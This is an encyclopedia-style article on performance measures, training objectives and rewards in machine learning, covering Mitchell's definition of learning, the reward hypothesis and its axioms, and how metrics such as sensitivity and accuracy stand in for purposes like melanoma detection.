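# Performance measures in machine learning and the purposes they are meant to serve

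## What it means for a program to learn: task, experience and performance measure

In machine learning, a performance measure is a rule that turns a program's behaviour on some task into a score. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers let an algorithm adjust a program until it does well on examples or in trial runs, rather than writing out the program's rules themselves. Spam filters, speech recognizers and chatbots are all made this way. Somebody has to define "does well" in a form that a computer can calculate. The score is at best a stand-in for what the people who build or buy the program want from it, such as catching a cancer early.

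The usual textbook definition of learning, from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), includes a performance measure. A program learns from experience *E*, relative to a class of tasks *T* and a performance measure *P*, when *E* raises its score on those tasks. Let $f_E$ be the program after experience $E$, and $P(f_E, T)$ its score. The program learns if $P(f_E, T)$ rises as $E$ grows, which is close to the wording in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Machine learning*. The definition does not mention understanding or what the program is trying to do.

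### A checkers program

Mitchell's example is a program that learns checkers (draughts). The task *T* is playing checkers, the performance measure *P* is the percentage of games the program wins in the world tournament, and the experience *E* is the chance to play against itself.

The designer still has to settle what exactly the program should learn. Mitchell considers a function $V$ that gives every board position a value: 100 for a final position that is a win, −100 for a loss, 0 for a draw. A position in mid-game gets the value of the best final position that the player can reach from it by playing optimally to the end. This $V$ is correct and of no practical use, because computing it means working through every way the game could continue. So the program learns an approximation:

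$$\hat V(b) = w_0 + w_1\,bp + w_2\,rp + w_3\,bk + w_4\,rk + w_5\,bt + w_6\,rt$$

Here $bp$ and $rp$ count the black and red pieces on board $b$, $bk$ and $rk$ count the black and red kings, $bt$ counts the red pieces that black threatens to take, and $rt$ counts the black pieces that red threatens to take. The $w$'s are weights that the program adjusts as it learns.

The learning algorithm takes a position from a game and looks up the program's own estimate for the position that follows. It treats that estimate as the right answer, $V_{train}(b)$. The error is $V_{train}(b) - \hat V(b)$, and the algorithm shifts each weight a little to reduce it:

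$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + c \cdot f_i \cdot error(b)$$

where $f_i$ is the count that goes with the weight and $c$ is a small constant. Suppose the program rates a position at 20 and the next one at 30. The error is 10. With $c = 0.001$ and eight black pieces on the board, $w_1$ goes up by 0.08. The algorithm then picks another position and does it again, many thousands of times.

Neither *P* nor any tournament appears in that procedure. The update rule shrinks the gap between one estimate and the next. Winning affects the updates only through the values of final positions, in games that the program played against itself.

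Mitchell asks whether the training experience is representative of the performance goal. Riddle (1999), in course notes that follow the book, sees an "obvious danger" in a program that has only played itself. Its training covers the positions that its own play produces, and a tournament opponent may produce others. Engineers choose self-play anyway because it yields a lot of data and because the world champion is probably not available to train the program. Riddle adds that most theories of machine learning assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, an assumption that practitioners must often violate.

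In *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994), Susan Epstein tested how the opponent affects programs that learn two-person board games. Leading a program repeatedly down the same few high-quality lines of play prepared it too narrowly. Adding variety by random choice was unreliable, and a program that directed its own training could miss important situations altogether. Yet by the late 1990s, a backgammon program trained by self-play played at a level close to the human world champions. The definition does not help determine whether *E* prepares a program for *P*, so this has to be found out case by case.

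### Simon's definition and Scott's objections

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined learning by improvement before Mitchell did. In 1983 he described learning as any change in a system that lets it do better the next time it meets the same task, or another task from the same population. In his conference paper *Learning*, from the same year, Paul Scott called this the most widely accepted broad definition in the field, but argued that it includes some changes that are not learning and excludes some learning.

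Defining learning as improved performance is both too broad and too narrow. Scott shaves better after putting a new blade in his razor, yet nobody would call each change of blade an instance of learning. He also tells readers that he was born on a Tuesday, and they learn this even though it is hard to think of any performance that it improves. Excluding useless facts doesn't solve the problem, Scott argues, because a fact can become useful after it is learned. In his example, a visitor to a strange town happens to notice where the public library is, which is useless until a stranger asks the way. The visitor learned the fact on noticing it, before there was any task for it to help with.

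Scott's last case is a real program, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which was one of the earliest programs that learned. Its scoring formula was a weighted sum, like Mitchell's. When the program learned from games against weak opponents, it got better at beating weak players but worse at beating strong ones. Scott's explanation is that the formula works as a model of the opponent, on the assumption that the opponent looks ahead for the best move and tries to gain an advantage in pieces, so games against weak players produce a model of a weak player. Scott relies on Samuel's own account and gives no figures for the decline, so the case shows that this can happen but not how large the effect is.

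Scott prefers to define learning as "the organization of experience", meaning any process by which a system builds a record of its past dealings with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. This definition doesn't mention performance, so it handles the Tuesday and library examples. But it also means that engineers can no longer use a test to tell whether a program has learned, and testing is most of what they do.

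The razor blade example mostly fails as an objection to Mitchell's definition, because Mitchell requires the improvement to come from experience, and a new blade is not experience. (A textbook chapter also titled *Learning* handles the blade differently, by counting only deliberate or directed changes in a system's "knowledge structure".) The Tuesday example is still a problem. A defender of Mitchell can invent a task for it, such as a quiz on the birthdays of computer scientists with *P* as the share of right answers, and then the reader has learned something. But with that much freedom to invent tasks, nearly any stored fact will count as learning under some *P*.

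Samuel's program got better against weak players and worse against strong ones, with the same past games and the same weights in both cases. No further fact would settle whether it had really learned, because "it has learned" is incomplete until someone specifies the performance measure *P*, much as "it is to the left" is incomplete until someone specifies a reference point.

The same holds for programs that only get faster. In explanation-based learning, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes it, a program uses knowledge it already has to work out a general rule, then stores the rule for later use. It reaches answers sooner, but it could have derived them before. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, treats this as a separate kind of learning, in which a system becomes more efficient but its knowledge does not change. Mitchell's definition needs no separate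 kind, because the program has learned a good deal if *P* is speed and nothing if *P* is accuracy. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* lists speed as one possible measure of improvement, alongside accuracy and new skills.

### Purpose, task, measure, objective, goal

Suppose a group of hospitals commissions a program to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin. Engineers collect 20,000 photographs of moles, each with a biopsy result that settles whether the mole was a melanoma. They hold back 4,000 for testing and train a neural network (a formula with many adjustable weights) on the other 16,000. For each photograph, the network estimates the probability of melanoma as a number between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.5 or above, the program labels the mole a melanoma.

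When people talk about what such a program is "for", what it is "optimizing" or what its "goal" is, they can mean at least five different things.

| | What it is | Melanoma program | Checkers program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What people want the system to bring about in the world | Fewer deaths from melanoma, without surgeons cutting out harmless moles in great numbers | A machine that can beat strong human players |
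| Task (*T*) | The kind of problem the system gets | Label a photograph of a mole as melanoma or not | Play checkers |
| Performance measure (*P*) | The rule that turns behaviour on the task into a score | Share of the 4,000 held-back photographs that the program labels correctly | Percentage of tournament games won |
| Training objective | The quantity that the learning algorithm itself raises or lowers | A loss, computed on the other 16,000 photographs | Squared error between one board estimate and the next |
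| Learned goal | What the trained system's behaviour or inner workings are directed at, if anything | Possibly the signs of melanoma, possibly something that went along with them in these photographs | Possibly positions with a high estimated value |

A correct label can save a patient only if the patient comes in, a doctor believes the program or at least takes a second look, and a surgeon operates in time. These steps separate the task of labelling photographs from the purpose of saving lives, and the photographs contain no information about them. *P* is narrower still, because it is only one way to score the labels. The hospitals could just as well measure the share of melanomas that the program catches, and choosing between such metrics requires an argument about how much harm each kind of mistake does.

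A program can score well on a performance measure without serving the measure's purpose. In a toy example from the lecture slides *Intro to Machine Learning*, the task is to sell CDs, the experience comes from trying different locations and prices, and the performance measure *P* is the number of CDs sold. A program that priced every CD at one cent would score very well on *P*, but the shopkeeper, who presumably wanted to make money, would lose it.

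The word "goal" causes the most confusion, because engineers use it to mean what the user asks for. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes a system as an artifact that people build to achieve a specific purpose, with tasks set by the user. Molina writes that one can quantify a self-driving car's success by its travel time, as well as by safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. The destination is the passenger's goal. Researchers dispute whether the car's software itself has anything that deserves to be called a goal, and whether that goal would match what its trainers scored it on.

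### Why the training objective is usually not the measure

Even if the hospitals care about the share of correct labels, that measure is hard to use for training the network because of how training works. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* gives the usual method for neural networks: start with random weights, compute the error on the training data, make small adjustments to the weights that reduce the error, and repeat until the error reaches a certain minimum. Each step requires knowing which small adjustment helps.

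Accuracy doesn't supply that information. Suppose the network gives a real melanoma a probability of 0.40, so the program wrongly labels it harmless. A small change to the weights raises the probability to 0.41. That is progress, but the label is still wrong, so accuracy hasn't changed. A plot of accuracy against any one weight is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. On the flat parts the slope is zero, which gives an algorithm that relies on slopes no direction for adjusting the weights.

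Engineers therefore minimize a loss, a number that goes down smoothly as the network's outputs approach the right answers. A common choice for yes-or-no problems is the log loss. With $y_i = 1$ for a melanoma and $0$ otherwise, and $p_i$ for the network's estimate,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

For the melanoma above, the step from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the loss on that photograph from 0.916 to 0.892. The algorithm can detect this improvement and continue in the same direction.

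The second obstacle is that *P* concerns photographs the network has not trained on. Once the algorithm has adjusted the weights to fit a photograph, that photograph can no longer be used to measure *P*. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville explain in *How Learning Differs from Pure Optimization*, a section of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), that *P* is defined on the test set and may be intractable, so people reduce a different function "in the hope that doing so will improve *P*".

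A lower log loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose two photographs both show melanomas. One version of the network gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51, so both labels are right and the average loss is 0.673. Another version gives 0.99 and 0.45. Its average loss is lower, at 0.404, but it misses a cancer, so its accuracy is 50% instead of 100%. Over thousands of photographs the two measures tend to move together, which is why the method works as well as it does. The network can also overfit by picking up irrelevant details of the 16,000 training photographs, so that the training loss keeps falling while the score on the held-back 4,000 gets worse.

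A loss of this kind needs a right answer for every example, and in many problems nobody has these answers. No one can label every move in a game of checkers as correct or incorrect, but anyone can see who won. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for such cases. The program is in some state (a board position), takes an action (a move), and reaches a new state. It receives a reward, which is a number for what it did, say 1 for reaching a won position and 0 otherwise. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the ideal policy has the highest expected total reward up to the end of the game.

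A reward of 0 or 1 looks just as hard to follow by small steps as accuracy was. The way round it is to let the program choose its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights $\theta$. For a single choice, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ and $R(a)$ is the reward for it. Even if $R$ only ever takes the values 0 and 1, $J$ changes smoothly with the weights, because making a successful action slightly more probable makes the average slightly higher. The algorithm has a slope again. It has to estimate that slope from trial runs, which is slow and noisy, so where right answers exist engineers generally use them.

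### Language models and their several measures

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in stages, and *T*, *E* and the training objective change from stage to stage.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token. The experience is a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the loss is again the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The training objective and the natural *P* are nearly the same here, since developers can compute the same loss on text they held back from training. After this stage the model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, because web pages often contain such lists. Developers usually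 then train it with the same loss on examples of good answers.

Next come the raters. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. There are far too few people to rate every answer during training, so developers fit a second network, the reward model $r$, to the choices they have collected. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, a standard loss is

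$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the model itself as the policy and each token as an action, to produce answers that $r$ scores highly. If *P* at this stage is how often people prefer the model's answers, the training objective is a network's imitation of those people.

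In a further stage, automatic checks supply the reward. The model works through a mathematics problem whose answer the developers already know, or writes code that has to pass a set of tests, and it gets a 1 if the check succeeds and a 0 if it fails. The check costs little to run and can be repeated as often as needed, but it covers only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

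As with Samuel's checkers player, whether the model learned during the rater stage depends on the performance measure. Raters like its answers more than before, but it can become worse at predicting ordinary web text, the task it was scored on in the first stage.

When developers announce a finished model, they mostly report its results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Some organizations combine many benchmarks into one index. As Molina points out, someone has to choose which tasks go into such an index and how much weight each one gets, and there is no consensus on how to do it.

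## Whether a purpose can be written as a number to maximize

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that a system receives over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, some reward captures what the hospitals want from their melanoma program and the engineers only have to find it, but if it is false, such a reward may not exist.

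Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether a purpose can be written as a number to maximize depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives each phrase of Sutton's reward hypothesis a mathematical meaning, then works out the conditions a purpose must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

### What each phrase means

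Bowling and colleagues define a purpose as a preference between histories, where a history is a step-by-step record of what a system observed and did. Because chance plays a part, the preference must also cover probability distributions over histories, such as a 90% chance of one and a 10% chance of another. The environment is not part of the purpose, so a doctor can prefer histories in which the patient lives whether or not any program can produce them.

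These preferences carry over to policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

The "cumulative sum" needs two numbers for every step $t$: a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which scales down everything that comes later. A history of three steps is then worth

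$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\,\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

If every discount is 1, this is a plain total. A constant discount below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and a discount of 0 means nothing afterwards counts. The reward and the discount may depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Researchers call a reward with this property Markov, or memoryless.

The hypothesis is that for any preference of this kind, some $r$ and $\gamma$ rank all policies in the same order as the preference does.

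### Five axioms and a theorem

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be distributions over histories. The theorem rests on five axioms.

- Completeness: of any two distributions, you prefer one or you are indifferent. Having no view is not an option.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: your preference between $A$ and $B$ stays the same if a coin toss may replace whichever you choose with the same $C$.
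- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$ in your preference, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by $\gamma(t)$. The step can leave the preference as it was, weaken it or wipe it out, but it can't reverse it.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a preference satisfies these four if and only if there is a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each history, such that the better distribution always has the higher expected $u$. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

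The fifth axiom mentions the strength of a preference, which gambles make it possible to define. Written out, it requires indifference between two gambles:

$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

where $t\cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by $A$, and the probability $p$ is $1/(1+\gamma(t))$. Taking expected utilities on both sides and rearranging gives $u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$. Now let $B$ be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and call $u(t)$ the reward $r(t)$. The result, for any history $h$, is

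$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if $u$ has this form. So the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the purposes that satisfy the axioms.

### A purpose that fails, and how to repair it

Suppose the hospitals also want a program that books exactly one biopsy for each suspicious mole. Let $a$ be the event of booking. A history in which $a$ happens exactly once is worth 1, and any other history is worth 0.

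This purpose satisfies the first four axioms, because it gives every history a number and one can average the numbers. But a history consisting of $a$ alone is worth 1, so $r(a)=1$. Then

$$u(aa) = r(a) + \gamma(a)\,u(a) = 1 + \gamma(a)$$

which is at least 1, since a discount can't be negative. It should be 0. The fifth axiom has failed: booking is better than not booking, but with a booking already in front, not booking is better. A shared first step has reversed the preference.

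The fix is to include in the observation whether the program has already booked. A first booking and a repeat booking are then different steps, so they can have different rewards.

| Step | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Book, no booking on record | 1 | 1 |
| Book, booking already on record | −1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 1 |

The first booking adds 1 to the total. The second brings the total back to 0, and its discount of 0 prevents later bookings from lowering it further. The purpose is the same as before, and only what the system observes has changed.

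Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest this remedy for preferences that depend on the past. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and derive the description of the situation from the goal. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there count as the same. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café must form a separate category.

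The fifth axiom is no longer a restriction if the remedy is taken to its limit, so that the observation contains the entire past. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that it brings, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, and these changes add up to the right total for any purpose that satisfies the first four axioms. Language models are close to this situation because the model's observation is all the text so far, so a reward for giving a warning exactly once in an answer is easy to define. In most other problems, using the complete history makes learning difficult, because almost no history occurs twice and the system has little to learn from.

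### When the purpose belongs to the designer

So far the preference and the reward have both been about what the system itself observes, but the hospitals' purpose concerns something the melanoma program doesn't observe. The program sees a photograph, while the hospitals may learn two years later whether the patient is alive.

Bowling and colleagues treat this as a separate case. The designer has a stream of observations of their own, which may include more than the agent sees, and the preference is over the designer's histories. The same axioms apply and the same theorem follows. The designer works out the reward from their own observations, multiplies in the discounts, and passes the agent a bare number. The agent may have no way of computing that number from what it sees. (Whether a trained agent then aims at the number is a different question.)

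This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because the designer can keep whatever records the purpose requires. For example, the reward can include survival even though no photograph shows it. But the theorem does not guarantee that the agent can learn much from a reward that arrives two years late.

### Purposes as behaviour

The hypothesis is trivially true under a much weaker reading, in which the purpose is for the system to take a prescribed action in every state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other expresses this purpose. But whoever writes that reward must already know the right action in every state. For the checkers program, this would mean knowing the best move in every position, which would leave nothing for the program to learn.

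Skalse and Abate (2024) raise another objection to this reading in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. In complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the policies that training does find. They therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can use a reward to convey what she wants from a learning agent. She may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories of fixed length. For each of the three, the paper proves that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward.

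One of its examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. A smaller example, with two states and two actions, makes it easier to see how a reward can fail. Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. He can take the first action in the first state and the second action in the second state, or the reverse. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal as well. No Markov reward can make both acceptable policies optimal without also making the unacceptable ones optimal.

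Abel and colleagues also found such cases when they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real purposes are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often real purposes have no suitable reward.

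Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to a violation of the fifth axiom. A richer state fixes it, as it did for the booking program. Bob needs a record of what he did in the other state, much as the robot on the grid needs to know which way it went last time. Another of the 2021 counterexamples depends on how the agent would act in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this one out from the start, because they assign the same value to any two policies that produce identical histories. This seems right for most purposes, though an engineer who worries about rare emergencies may well care what a system would do in a state it hasn't yet reached.

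### Values that don't compare

Better record-keeping solves the problem with the fifth axiom but not with the other four. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues against completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Just as a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball but not simply greater, Chang holds that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common scale.

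Someone who can't decide between two options may not be indifferent, because indifference is a definite judgment. Suppose hospitals are choosing between a program that misses fewer melanomas and one that causes fewer needless operations. If they were exactly indifferent, a slight improvement to the first program should make them choose it. If they still can't decide, they weren't indifferent. A single reward still sets a fixed number of needless operations per death, whether or not anyone holds that view.

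The engineers can reply that the program has to label each mole one way or the other, so its labels will imply some rate. This is a good reason to pick a number, but it doesn't show that the number was part of the purpose before they picked it.

Transitivity seems a safe assumption for one person thinking clearly, but a group that decides by majority vote can violate it. Suppose three hospitals vote on programs X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No reward can reproduce this cycle, so the hospitals will need some procedure other than majority voting before they have a purpose to write down.

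The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goal is distinct from how they behave in pursuing it. That distinction is fair, but designers usually have to rely on people's choices to learn what they want.

### Risk and limits on averages

Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. This preference is consistent with the independence axiom, because utility can rise more slowly than money. But such a utility is a problem for memoryless rewards. Suppose the utility of a total is its square root, and each win is worth 900. One win has a utility of 30 and two have 42.4, so the discount factor must be about 0.41. The discounted sum for three wins is then 47.6, but their utility is 52.0. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much one has already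 won, and a memoryless reward cannot take that into account.

Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total that equals a curved function of another reward's total for all possible histories. They conclude that none of the standard risk-averse utilities can be expressed. The result depends on the fixed discount. With the variable discount that Bowling and colleagues allow, the exponential utility can be expressed. If $c$ is the gain from a step and $C$ the undiscounted total of later gains, the utility $1-e^{-\alpha (c+C)}$ equals $(1-e^{-\alpha c}) + e^{-\alpha c}(1-e^{-\alpha C})$, which is a reward plus a discount times the utility of the rest. This is possible because, under this utility, a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on past winnings. For the other standard utilities, the observation has to include the running total.

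Another kind of caution does violate independence. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, many of them take the 10% chance. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice both times. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite this as a class of purposes that reward can't express. Whether it is a flaw in the hypothesis or in the people is an old dispute in economics, and the theorem doesn't resolve it.

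Limits on averages, which are common in practice, fail in a similar way. Suppose the hospitals want to catch as many melanomas as possible, provided that needless operations average at most 10 per thousand patients.

| Program | Melanomas caught | Needless operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9.5 | 16 |
| C | 7 | 2 |

The hospitals prefer A to B because B breaks the limit. If a coin toss replaces their choice with C half the time, A and C average 7.5 melanomas and 5 operations, while B and C average 8.25 melanomas and 9 operations. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the hospitals now prefer the one with B. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal and conclude that problems with constraints like this don't always fit their notion of a purpose. One could equally conclude that their notion leaves out a kind of goal that hospitals have every day. A limit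 on the average is sometimes a rough substitute for a fixed penalty per operation, which a reward can express, but sometimes it reflects how many surgeons and beds are available.

### Reward is enough, and whether one number is enough

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the bolder reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. It concerns which abilities a system would develop in pursuit of a reward, whereas the earlier hypothesis concerns what a reward can express. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts much of the reward-is-enough hypothesis but rejects the assumption that the reward is a single number.

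Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social bonds, which matter on different time scales. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that fixed weights miss some good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more, so the balanced policy is never chosen.

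This example is weaker than it looks, because tossing a coin between the first two policies averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both counts. The balanced policy therefore appeals only to someone who wants balance in every history. For that person, the value of a history is a curved function of its two totals. Valuing histories this way satisfies the first four axioms, and a reward can express it once the observation includes those totals. If balance between the averages matters instead, independence fails and no such fix is available. Skalse and Abate prove that, for averages, a single Markov reward can reproduce a combination of several aims only if the combination is a weighted sum.

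*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that several drives don't refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can include weights that vary with context. It objects instead to the form of the drives, which act as minimum requirements. Here too it matters whether the requirement applies to an average or to the animal's actual condition. If an observation includes the level of salt in the blood, a reward can depend on whether that level is high enough.

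Aims ranked in a strict order of priority violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a "Safety First" axiom for an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No gamble involving that outcome can then be exactly as good as a mediocre safe alternative. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, the paper shows that such a purpose needs a reward with two components, the second of which counts only when the first is tied.

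Few purposes, when spelled out, give one goal strict priority over all others. If avoiding deaths had strict priority, the hospitals would have to operate on any mole with a one-in-a-billion chance of being a melanoma, provided the operation itself carried less risk. Even if it did have strict priority, a large enough weight on deaths would rank any finite list of policies in exactly the same way. But nobody knows how large that weight must be without knowing the policies and the environment.

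Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on any axiom. A system that keeps its aims separate can adapt quickly when people change the weights on them, whereas one that has only ever received the total has to learn again. They add that methods for lists of numbers are more general, since a single number is a special case of a list. Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some reward with several components can pick out that set, which a single number can't always do. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by what each can express.

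Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan list the reward hypothesis among their dogmas but concede that it shouldn't be called one. They want researchers to know which axioms they accept when they write a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. David Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and the two papers agree about the theorem.

### A reward that exists and a reward that someone can find

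If a purpose satisfies the axioms, the theorem guarantees that a reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it, but someone has to supply the preference as input.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe the standard way to turn preferences into numbers. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Each outcome in between is matched with an equally good gamble between those two, and its number is the gamble's probability of the best outcome. For the hospitals, the best outcome is a healthy patient with no operation and the worst is a death, so a doctor would have to say what chance of death is exactly as bad as a needless scar. If the answer is one in 10,000, one death counts as much as 10,000 scars. If it is one in 100,000, one death counts as much as 100,000 scars. Few doctors could say with confidence which answer is theirs. The problem arises even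 with household chores. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to put a number on the harm of a scuffed wall.

Abel and colleagues present an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward in reasonable time or reports that none exists. In one trial, a simulated robot had to cross a small grid containing a fire, and it slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. With the constructed reward, the robot quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies, both of which were very cautious near the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. The algorithm worked because it started from a full description of the grid and of the behaviour the researchers wanted.

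Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give a natural example, the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started. This is hard to express as a reward because it concerns what could happen, while a reward depends only on what happens. In a known building, an engineer can list the rooms from which there is no way back and penalize entering them, but no reward of the ordinary kind works for an unknown building.

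Many different rewards can express the same purpose, but some are more useful for training than others. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares them to differently worded sentences with the same meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because only the ranking that the rewards produce matters. Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but these can accidentally change the purpose being expressed. In one of the paper's examples, a runner training for a marathon adds the goal of beating yesterday's time. Unless slower days count against the runner, the best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and improve again.

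The fifth axiom matters most here because it limits how many numbers the designer must set. With ten kinds of step and histories of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories, and without the axiom each could need its own utility. The axiom reduces this to a reward and a discount for each kind of step, or 20 numbers in all. The repair to the booking program increases that count. If the observation records whether each of the ten kinds of step has already happened, there are 1,024 possible records and 20,480 numbers to set. Recording the entire past can make any purpose that satisfies the first four axioms satisfy the fifth as well, but the designer must then judge every history separately.

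## How a measure is chosen to stand in for a purpose

Engineers usually choose a standard metric, compute it on the data they have, and decide whether the result is high enough. Few first ask a doctor, for example, how to weigh scars from unnecessary biopsies against deaths from missed cancers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. It argues that each choice contains a value judgement, even if nobody notices making it, and uses melanoma detection as its example throughout.

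### Which errors to count

Suppose the hospitals screen 100,000 people from the general population, with one photograph each, and 200 of them have a melanoma. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 99,800, so its accuracy is 99.8% even though it finds none of the melanomas.

Three other metrics keep the two kinds of error apart:

- Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall, is the share of melanomas that the program flags.
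- Specificity is the share of harmless moles that it clears.
- Precision is the share of flagged moles that really are melanomas.

A program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% finds 180 of the 200 melanomas and raises 4,990 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.99%, almost five points below that of the program that always outputs "no". Its precision is 3.5%, so about 28 of every 29 people it flags are healthy.

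Accuracy ranks the two programs in the wrong order here because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose a miss is as bad as $U$ false alarms. Always saying "no" is then as bad as $200U$ false alarms, and the other program is as bad as $20U + 4{,}990$. The second total is lower when $180U > 4{,}990$, so the hospitals should prefer the other program if a miss is worse than about 28 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such $U$ is contentious, since it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system.

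Most standard metrics have a $U$ built in, so choosing one doesn't avoid the problem. For accuracy, $U$ is 1, so a miss counts the same as a false alarm. When a disease is rare, a common alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives 50% to the program that always outputs "no" and 92.5% to the other program. But with 200 melanomas and 99,800 harmless moles, one extra miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 499 extra false alarms do. Its $U$ is therefore 499, which reflects how rare melanoma is rather than how bad it is to miss one.

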